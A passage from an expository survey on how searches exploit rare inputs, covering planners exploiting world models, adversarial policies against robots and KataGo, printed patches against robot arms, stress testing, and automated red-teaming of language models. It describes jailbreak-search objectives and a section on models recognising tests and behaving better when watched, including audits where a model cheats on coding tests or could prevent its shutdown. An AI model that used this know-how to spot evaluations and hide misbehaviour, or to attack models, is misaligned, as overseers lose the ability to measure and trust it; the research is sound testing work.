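Later work has changed the theory. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a different training loss can remove the harmful effect of long horizons when actions are discrete, a result it credits to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert and the physical system are both stable. If a deviation doubles at every step, for example, one millimetre becomes about a metre after ten steps. The same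 paper shows that plain imitation avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough, which again suggests that missing data is the cause.

Many current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. A common explanation for why this helps is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation, because policies that compute a new action at every step from an earlier observation did about as well as policies with action chunks. DAgger remains in use, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method against compounding errors.

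### How a planner exploits a learned model

A controller can plan with a world model instead of imitating an expert. The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner simulates many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result. This selection favours sequences whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose a planner compares ten well-known plans, all worth 5 and predicted accurately, with 1,000 poorly known plans, all worth 0. The model's errors on the poorly known plans are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, or about 6.5. The planner therefore typically chooses a poorly known plan that looks worth about 6.5 and gets 0. The chance that at least one poorly known plan looks worth more than 5 is 99.8%. With only ten poorly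 known plans, the chance would be 6%, so a wider search makes the mistake more likely.

The model in this example is right on average about the poorly known plans, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest prediction. If the true values of these plans also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan is better than most of them, but its predicted value is about 7.2 and its true value is about 1.4. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same effect when choosing from recorded data. An option with very few samples can look best by chance, even if there is clear evidence in the data that another option is good.

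Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in published world models that predict the future from camera images. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats this 30 times. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round. In the Wall task, where the controller must get through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved.

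Planners do not always fail like this. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and six lost at most 8%. On Wall, the failures came partly from errors in the training data as well as gaps in it, since many of the bad plans also exploited position labels that disagreed with the images.

Tian and colleagues tested whether failing plans could be detected by checking if they led to unfamiliar states. They measured how far the last predicted state was from its nearest neighbour in the training data, but this distance was no better than guessing at telling failing plans from successful ones, with an AUC of 47% on Wall and 46% on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The planner had selected plans whose predicted end looked like the goal, so the predictions looked normal even when the plan failed. Limiting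 each action to the range found in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on Cube, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Checking whether the actions and the predicted states fit together did help. A small second network estimates the total movement between two consecutive predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if the planned actions do not add up to that total. On Wall, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) changes the model instead of the planner. Like DAgger, it carries out the planner's own action sequences and trains the world model on the results.

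### Penalties on unlikely plans

A more general remedy is to lower the score of plans that differ from past experience. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, start from the objective

predicted return + α · log p(plan),

where p is the density of the plan's states and actions in past experience, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They do not compute p. They add noise to recorded states and actions, and train a network g to remove it. In theory, the best such network moves a noisy point x in the direction in which density rises:

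g(x) − x = σ² · (gradient of log p at x),

where σ is the size of the noise and p is the density of the noisy data. The penalty is the squared length of this correction, ‖g(x) − x‖². A plan that the network would change a lot therefore gets a lower score.

A test of the penalty used a simulated chemical reactor and a model trained on about half a million steps of operation. Without the penalty, the optimised plan changed the valves abruptly, and the actual pressure exceeded its limit. With the penalty, the reactor reached the target production rate in about ten hours, much faster than under a controller designed by engineers.

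In another test, a simulated two-legged runner had to run as fast as possible. The cross-entropy method scored 10,955 on average without the penalty and 12,967 with it, though with standard deviations of about 3,000. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. The gradient-based planner's results are the stronger evidence, and they fit the idea that a more powerful optimiser exploits a model's errors more.

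The penalty measures how steeply the density changes, not how low it is. In principle, the penalty could be close to zero where the density is lowest between two clusters of familiar plans. Boney and colleagues mention that a walker can step with the left foot or the right, but a movement in between fails. Such a movement might receive little penalty.

The penalty also discourages exploration. When the runner learned from scratch, it found an effective gait within a few attempts but stopped improving after about ten. A method without the penalty eventually did better.

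### Keeping the whole trajectory familiar

A minimum density requirement can fail even if the controller knows the density exactly, because a familiar action may lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar. Suppose action A has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where the best available action has a density of 0.001. Action B has a density of 0.3 and leads to a state from which the controller can stay above 0.2 indefinitely. A rule that requires a density of at least 0.1 at the current step allows both actions.

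Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, replace the current density with the lowest density that the controller will have to pass through, assuming it acts as well as possible from then on. For a state s₀ and action a₀, they define

G(s₀, a₀) = min over future actions of [ max over times t of −log P(s_t, a_t) ],

where P is the density of states and actions in the training data. Action A then counts as 0.001 and action B as 0.2, and the rule allows only B. If the controller takes an action for which G is at most −log c, some next action will also satisfy that limit, so it can always keep the density at c or above. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use in a similar way to prove that a system will stay near a resting point.

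To learn G from recorded data, they train a normalising flow to estimate −log P, use that as the starting value for G, and repeatedly apply

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) },

where s′ is the state that follows s and a. Each repetition takes one more future step into account. Planning further ahead with an ordinary density limit is not a full substitute. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a problem in which the controller sees the dead end too late.

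They compared this limit with an ordinary density limit, a limit on the disagreement between several world models, and no limit at all. The tasks, all simulated, were controlling a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient's blood sugar. With the best threshold for each method, the new limit gave the highest median reward on every task. The threshold mattered a great deal. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, reached its goal with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one, staying close to the data but accomplishing nothing.

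The guarantee requires a correct G, and G depends on a learned density, which training constrains least where data are rare. Methods that look ahead inside a learned world model have a similar weakness. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the model, in an unfamiliar situation, predicted that the robot would jump from the edge of failure to a safe state, so a safety check based on that prediction would not detect the problem.

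### Pessimism and rare good actions

Offline reinforcement learning looks for a good policy in a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying anything out. The standard precaution is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of poorly documented actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

value of action a in state s = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s, a),

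where Γ is large if the data rarely contain a in s. In the example with 1,000 poorly known plans, a penalty of 4 lowers the best-looking one from 6.5 to 2.5, and the planner correctly chooses a plan worth 5. The methods differ in how they apply the penalty. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty, while *MOReL* (2020) ends the simulated episode once uncertainty passes a threshold. *MOReL* reported the best results of its time on standard simulated control tasks.

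Pessimism also has a theoretical advantage, because a method without it may need data on every policy it could choose. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a pessimistic method can learn a policy that competes with any policy the data cover well.

The penalty depends on how rare an action is in the data, so it applies to good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose one of the poorly known plans is really worth 8. After the penalty of 4, it looks better than the well-known plans only if the model overestimates it by more than 1, which happens 31% of the time. In the other 69% of cases, the planner passes over the best plan.

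*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests a penalty on disagreement between reward models, using a choice between two slot-machine arms. All the recorded data came from one arm, which paid out half the time. The models disagreed about ten times as much about the unseen arm, so a large enough penalty made the system choose the familiar arm on all 100 pulls. If the unseen arm paid out 90% of the time, the system would win about 50 times instead of nearly 90. A system without the penalty tried the unseen arm briefly and then settled on the better one. It did slightly worse than the penalized system when the unseen arm was worse, and much better when the unseen arm was better.

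Trying a bandit arm does little harm, whereas a robot may not survive a bad experiment. But Ni and colleagues also tested a method without penalties on 33 recorded datasets from simulated control tasks. Overall it matched the leading pessimistic methods, and it did best on low-quality data, where good actions are scarce. It still accounted for uncertainty by cutting simulated trajectories short when the models disagreed too much.

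Similar penalties appear in adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures, and in methods that use trajectory optimisation to build examples for people to judge.

### Opponents that create unlikely states

A penalty on a controller's own plans offers less protection if another agent causes the unlikely state. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated contests between two robots. They kept the policy of one robot, the victim, fixed and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent could change what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

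In one game, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The trained adversary won 86%, although it never stood up and mostly lay on the ground in contorted positions. Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the victim by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The blinded victim won 99% of its games against the adversary, but did worse than before against a normal blocker. The attack therefore worked through what the victim observed, since the adversary hardly blocked the way. Replacing the adversary's position with a typical value was a crude form of purification, and it worked almost perfectly against this adversary.

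To find out whether the adversary put the victim in unfamiliar states, they recorded the victim's network activity during games against a normal opponent and fitted a density model to it, a mixture of 20 Gaussians. Activity during games against the adversary had the lowest likelihood. But an opponent that moved at random produced activity only slightly more likely, and it won less than 1% of games in the blocking game and in simulated sumo wrestling. In a penalty shoot-out, however, random or motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

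These results resemble those for noisy and attacked images. The adversary's success was associated with low density, but in most games low density without optimisation did little harm. Density would also be a poor way to detect attacks, because in one version of sumo, two normal opponents produced activity as unlikely as the random opponent did.

When the researchers trained the victim further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved victim, and it won at least as often as the first one had. It used a different method, lying on the ground so the victim tripped over it.

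### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so better players might have been harder to confuse. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and before each move it examines many possible continuations. The number it examines measures how hard it searches.

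Their adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best human players. At ten million per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary itself lost to human amateurs. It won against KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

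KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions, but after further training it won 47% of games against the same version at a higher level of search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences, each time with newly trained adversaries:

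| Defence | Attack | Continuations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
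| Different network design (vision transformer) | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often helped the defender. The attack that won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 continuations won only 4% when it searched 4,096. Several attacks also took little computation. The one without a ring took 6% of the computation used to train the program it beat, and the one with the 81% win rate took less than 5%.

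One simple explanation based on low density is that self-play rarely produces large rings, so KataGo never learned to judge them. The results of the defences only partly support this. Training on examples of an attack protected the program against that attack, but variants with a slightly different ring still worked, although people find them no harder to deal with. There may be so many variants that a few examples cover only a small share of them, much as balls around training images cover little of the space around a manifold. Or the network may have learned a wrong general rule for judging whether stones are safe, and would need a better one as well as more examples. The test of a different network design makes it unlikely that KataGo's original design is the cause, but it does not distinguish between these two explanations.

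### Printed patches and robot arms

An attacker can also use an object to create an unlikely input. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output a robot's movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, against a real robot arm controlled by one of these models, OpenVLA-7B. The researchers mounted the patch in the arm's workspace, facing the camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Each task had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without it.

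*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether an unfamiliar object in the image was enough to confuse a robot, using OpenVLA on a standard set of robot tasks. The robot failed 23.5% of the time without a patch and 39.5% of the time with an unoptimised patch. With optimised patches in the physical setting, it failed 79.3% of the time if the attacker had no access to the model's internals, and every time if the attacker had full access. The unfamiliar object thus added 16 percentage points to the failure rate and optimisation added another 40 to 60, so low density seems to be a real but smaller part of the problem here.

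The same study showed the effect on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers held the printed patch in view of the camera, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put the patch back.

An attacker may not need to know which model controls the robot. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made without access to the robot's model caused every attempt at three real tasks to fail, though the researchers ran each task only three times. They also note that physical attacks are harder than simulated ones, because a real arm's movements are smoothed, which partly compensates for wrong decisions. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) aims for a single patch that works across tasks and lets the attacker choose which object the robot will mishandle by where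 they place the patch.

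## The case for penalising implausible test cases

The adversaries that beat KataGo and the simulated robots found failures by searching for them. Engineers run similar searches to find a system's failures before its users do, and many of these searches penalise implausible test cases.

### The penalised objective

A search of this kind proposes an input x, runs the system on it and computes a failure score J(x), which might be the force of a crash or a judge's rating of a harmful answer. With a plausibility penalty, it looks for the input that maximises

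J(x) + λ · log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of x under a generative model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each tenfold drop in probability costs 2.3λ points. Boney and colleagues started from the same kind of objective when they penalised a planner's unlikely plans.

If all failures have the same score, the winner among them is the most probable one, for any λ above zero. If they differ in severity, λ determines how far severity can make up for a low probability. Suppose a search for crashes of a driverless car finds three candidates:

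| Crash | J | Probability per drive | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car swerves into the lane | 10 | 1 in a trillion | 7.2 | −3.8 | −17.6 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 8 | 1 in a million | 6.6 | 1.1 | −5.8 |
| Car ahead brakes hard in low sun | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | −0.6 | −5.2 |

Among the three crashes, the swerving car has the highest total if λ is below about 0.14, the braking car if λ is above about 0.87, and the pedestrian in between. But an uneventful drive has a failure score of 0 and a probability close to 1, so its total is about 0. Once λ exceeds 0.58, that total exceeds those of all three crashes, and the search returns the uneventful drive. Testers can prevent this by keeping λ small or by adding a large fixed reward for any failure.

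Testers usually want more than one failure, so some methods look for a whole distribution q of test cases. They maximise

average of J(x) over q − λ · KL(q ‖ p),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far q departs from the natural distribution p. To find the best q, define

q*(x) = p(x) · exp(J(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

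λ log Z − λ · KL(q ‖ q*).

Only the last term depends on q. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is q = q*. The search should therefore draw test cases in proportion to p(x) · exp(J(x)/λ).

In the example with λ = 0.5, a search confined to the three crashes would return the pedestrian 96.7% of the time, the braking car 3.2% and the swerving car 0.005%. If all crashes had the same score, the search would return each in proportion to its natural frequency. A developer who fixed the most common results would then fix the crashes that people are most likely to experience. This only works if p reflects how often situations occur, and a raw pixel likelihood does not.

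### Failures that no system could avoid

In many settings, a search can force a failure however good the system is. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, when nobody could avoid the collision. A search that ignores probability could return this crash for every car it tests, and engineers would learn nothing about how to improve any of them. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the most likely failure:

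1. Start a simulation from a fixed situation.
2. At each time step, choose a seed for the simulator's random-number generator. The seed determines the random events of that step, such as how a pilot turns or climbs.
3. Count the log-probability of those events as the reward for the step.
4. At the end of the run, add a fixed reward if the system failed. If it did not, subtract the distance by which it escaped.
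5. Use the total rewards to decide which sequences of seeds to explore in the next run, and keep the best run found so far.

The log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole run, so if the reward for failure is large enough, the best possible run is the most likely failure. The distance in step 4 helps the search before it has found any failure, because it distinguishes near misses from wide ones. The method also works on a program whose inner workings are secret, since repeating the same seeds reproduces the same run.

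Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found failures from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three.

Some of the failures with three aircraft revealed a real defect. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave all of them the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

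Many of the other failures were still far-fetched. In several, one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged such cases even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. The penalty cannot exclude these cases, since the most likely failure from a given starting situation may still be very unlikely. The objective also does not account for the probability of the starting situation, and the researchers had chosen ones that tended to produce near misses.

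The model's densities for these failures are hard to interpret. Two of the failures had densities that differed by a factor of about 10^15, but Lee and colleagues considered both operationally rare. Densities can rank similar encounters, but they do not give the probability that an encounter will happen.

A tester can also filter out unavoidable failures without using probability, by checking whether another system would have avoided them. Lee and colleagues describe a version of their search that runs two systems side by side and rewards cases in which only one fails. The swerving car would hit both, so this search would reject it even without a penalty.

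They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. One search looked for cases where only ACAS X failed, and the other for cases where only TCAS failed. Each kept 27,000 runs from 2,700 starting situations. ACAS X alone failed in 28 runs, from 10 starting situations, and TCAS alone failed in 39, from 22. Much larger studies by random simulation also found ACAS X safer. Their version of the search kept the likelihood term, so the results do not show how well the comparison would work without it.

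Random sampling found no failures when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time as their search. This is good evidence for searching but not for the penalty, because random sampling is not guided towards failures.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled how pedestrians accelerated and how much noise affected the car's sensors. It exploited a known weakness of the driving program, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. A neural network trained to choose these disturbances needed fewer calls to the simulator than tree search and found more likely collisions. However, much of the difference in likelihood came from small amounts of sensor noise that tree search left in place throughout the run.

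Koren and colleagues subtracted log(1 + M) at each step instead of using the log-probability, where M measures how far the disturbance is from the expected one, in units of its normal variation. This is easy to compute but can rank cases differently from the probability model. Two steps with M = 1 receive the same total penalty as one step with M = 3 and one with M = 0, but the second pair is about 33 times less probable under the bell-shaped distribution they assumed for pedestrians and sensors. They also treated walking at a steady speed as the expected behaviour for pedestrians whatever the car does, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

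### Cases that people can judge

Some searches produce cases for people to label, and a label provides little information if the person cannot tell what the case shows. Suppose a user has to decide whether a robot's behaviour is safe, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the user is right 95% of the time, each label provides 0.71 bits of information. If the behaviour is so strange that the user is right only 60% of the time, each label provides 0.03 bits, so about 25 of these labels would be needed to match one label from a user who is right 95% of the time.

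Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use a plausibility penalty for this reason. Their method, ReQueST, learns what a user wants by asking about behaviour that has not happened. It first trains a generative model on recorded experience. It then invents sequences of states and actions that maximise J + λ log p, asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains several neural networks on the labels to predict the user's rewards. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

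- Disagreement between the networks, which leads to questions whose answers are likely to change the predictions.
- High predicted reward, which reveals behaviour that the networks wrongly consider good.
- Low predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour that recorded experience may lack.
- Distance from everything the user has already labelled.

In a navigation task, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a square area while avoiding a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training, so methods that collected feedback only on behaviour it had carried out never learned to detect the trap. In the test it started nearby, and with these methods it fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST could collect feedback on any position. Its networks detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

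The search for high predicted reward also corrected a mistake before the agent acted on it. The first examples led the networks to predict that positions beyond the goal were better than the goal. The search immediately found those positions, and the user labelled them neutral.

ReQueST used λ = 0 on the navigation task, so the penalty did not affect these results. To measure its effect, Reddy and colleagues varied λ on three tasks, from no penalty to what they call λ = ∞, where each state had to be the one the model predicted from the previous state and action.

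| Task | Difference between training and test | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Digits 5–9 in training, 0–4 in the test | Intermediate λ |
| Navigation | Start in the opposite corner | λ = 0 (only 0 and ∞ tried) |
| Car-racing game | None | λ = ∞ |

Realistic questions worked best when test conditions matched training conditions, but questions that departed from the training data helped when the conditions differed. Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task as a check in which λ = 0 should perform best, so it adds little evidence about which setting to use elsewhere.

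The experiments are also weak evidence about human judgement, because all the users were programs. In the digit task, the "user" was a classifier that labelled each image by its nearest labelled neighbours. Such a program may mislabel strange images, but not necessarily the ones that would confuse a person.

In the racing game, the penalty term alone did not make the image sequences comprehensible, even at high values of λ. Reddy and colleagues solved this by starting each sequence from a real recorded state and limiting the changes the search could make at each step. If people are to judge the results, restricting how the search builds its cases may therefore work better than raising λ.

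### Realistic prompts for language models

For a language model, a test case is a prompt. No ordinary user would type the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained language models, called investigators, to write readable prompts that make a target model give a chosen response. For a response y, an investigator maximises the average over its own prompts x of

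log p(y | x) − β₁ log q(x) + β₂ log p(x),

where p is the target model and q is the distribution of the investigator's prompts. The first part rewards prompts that make the response likely, the second rewards variety, and the third is the plausibility penalty. By the same reasoning as before, the best q(x) is proportional to

p(y | x)^(1/β₁) · p(x)^(β₂/β₁).

With both weights equal to 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the investigator would write the prompts most likely to have preceded the response. For an experiment on web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which makes the penalty mild. If two prompts work equally well but one is a million times less probable, the investigator writes that one only ten times less often.

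The researchers first collect prompts, record the target's responses and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. In many of their tests, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the investigator began by imitating real users. They then have it write several prompts for each response and train it to prefer those that work better. With only this training, it often settled on "repeat after me" followed by the target text, which is readable but reveals nothing interesting, so further rounds penalise strategies from earlier rounds.

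To test for false statements, Li and colleagues searched for prompts that made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, support common misconceptions. With up to 25 attempts per misconception, they succeeded in 85.2% of 3,600 cases. For descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual, the figure was 80.7%. Some of the prompts were ordinary questions, such as how matadors provoke bulls. Part of the model's answer to that question suggested that the cape's colour provokes them.

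Most of this success did not depend on the later stages of training, since investigators that had only learned to guess prompts from responses already succeeded in 81.7% and 75.5% of cases. The judge was also a Llama 3.1 8B model, so some of the successes may be mistakes by the judge. Readable prompts are also not always typical. Another successful prompt was a dramatic first-person account of turning into a vampire, which may count as fiction rather than a request for facts.

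Several of these researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit lab that also developed the propensity bound (PRBO). According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a jobs page that profiles the lab, the PRBO gives a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a description. This helps in searching for prompts that trigger rare behaviours. If a prompt triggers a behaviour in one response in a million, 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it and provide no evidence that the prompt is better than any other.

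The bound gets round this by sampling from a second model that shows the behaviour more readily. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the formula. For a prompt x and a response y from the second model q, the reward is

λ · S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x),

where S measures how well the response fits the description and p is the model under test. Suppose the second model always shows the behaviour, and produces each such response in the same proportion as the tested model does. The last two terms then add up to the logarithm of the behaviour's rate. If a change to the prompt raises the rate from one in a million to one in 10,000, they rise from −13.8 to −9.2. The search can detect this improvement before the tested model has produced the behaviour even once.

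The formula for the bound resembles the penalised objective, but it uses the probability of the response, not of the prompt. It does not penalise a bizarre prompt if the response is likely to follow it, so prompts must be kept realistic in some other way. 3Blue1Brown reports that Transluce trained its agents to write realistic prompts in ordinary language. The agents found previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, including encouraging self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary.

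*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), later work at Transluce, extended these searches to six newer open-weight models and catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour that a single user message can trigger. One model made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about cleaning grout. Another described a dangerous self-harm ritual to a user who wanted a symbolic way to seal a promise with a friend. Neither request was gibberish, so developers cannot dismiss these failures on that ground.

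The results also had to be readable so that people could find and correct the automatic judge's mistakes, which the search exploited. An early version of the judge classified advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review conversations, and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the reviewers'. This would have been much harder if the search had produced incomprehensible text.

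The catalogue estimates how often a behaviour follows a prompt, from about 1% of responses to nearly all of them, but not how often users send such prompts. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about this research, points out that testers need to know this too, and mentions realistic simulations of users as one way to find out.

### Tests that a model recognises

A classifier treats an image the same way whether it comes from a tester or a user, but a language model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured failure rate will be only 1%. More realistic tests would bring the measured rate closer to the true one.

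Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested ways to do this with Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and simulating the computer environment. To measure realism, they showed a third model, the judge, the records of a test and a real coding session side by side and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly chose the test. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

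Petri normally invents all its materials. Giving it real instructions, tool descriptions and program code to use raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% over 50 tests. As in the racing game, the increase came from building the tests out of real material rather than from a likelihood term.

The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told to repair a program that could not pass one of its tests, without changing the tests. More realistic materials did not significantly change how often it cheated. For an older model, Sonnet 3.7, the rate rose slightly, but with large uncertainty. These results do not show that recognising tests was hiding much misbehaviour. But even the improved tests lost about two comparisons in three, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that a situation is real.

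Realistic materials did not help much when the situation itself was suspicious. In one test, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. Real materials alone left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

Real conversations can look like tests too. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real records with each other, it rated harmful requests from WildChat the least realistic. When they sent such requests to Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, about 1% of responses from both models mentioned that the conversation might be a test. A realism score from Sonnet 4.5 would penalise some harmful cases that really happen. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

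The measure also depends on the order in which the judge sees the records. Menon repeated this kind of comparison in March and April 2026 with ten test records and ten real ones. Tests looked more realistic when the judge saw them second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points, more than the 28 points that Kissane and colleagues gained from real materials. With the stronger Opus 4.5, it changed the rate by 7 to 9 points.

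Averaging over both orders did not remove the disagreement, as the win rates were still 28% to 45% with Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% with Opus. But when each judge rated the records one at a time, from 0 to 10, every test scored below every real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. Menon's samples were small, and it is unclear which procedure better matches how a model becomes suspicious during a test.

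Order effects probably do not explain all of the improvement that Kissane and colleagues found. Their tests also received higher realism ratings when the judge saw them alone, and the tested model mentioned being in a test less often. It is less certain how realistic the tests were. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, Menon put tests built from real materials in the favoured second position, and Opus still identified all of them as tests. Testers who rely on a realism score should therefore use a judge at least as good at spotting tests as the model they are testing.

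## The case against penalising implausible test cases

A plausibility penalty steers a search away from some of the system's real failures. This is reasonable if those failures will almost never occur in use and would do limited harm if they did. Critics doubt that either condition holds, and also doubt that a generative model can identify which failures will be that rare.

### Attackers choose their inputs

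The probability p in the penalised objective usually describes ordinary use. An attacker doesn't draw inputs from that distribution, so a failure's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, agree that attackers choose their inputs, but they reply that testers must then specify what an attacker can really do. They distinguish five sets of options:

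- The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody can notice.
- The attacker may change the input visibly but must keep its content. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, for example, as long as viewers can still watch the fight.
- The attacker may create any input that would not look suspicious to a person, such as a disguise that has to get past security guards.
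- The attacker may create any input that delivers a particular content, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
- The attacker may use any input at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone.

Most research on defences assumed something like the most restricted of these attackers, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system that such an attacker would threaten. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign doesn't need to compute a subtle pattern of stickers, because knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

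The wrong limits on test cases can make a system look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits was the strongest known against small pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by repainting the background of each digit while leaving the digit clearly readable. Drawing a line across the image at random also caused errors, typically within about six attempts.

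A plausibility limit therefore belongs in a security test only if something, such as a guard or a filter, would stop implausible inputs. Even such a defence may stop few attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports that a filter that accepts 99.9% of ordinary text lowered the strongest attack's average success rate only from 89% to 82% once the attack had been adapted to the filter.

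Attackers' options are harder to specify for language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers almost always leave these options unlimited, which makes attacks and defences hard to compare. One possible limit is the amount of computation an attacker can use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attack needs, on the grounds that real attackers have finite budgets and look for a good return.

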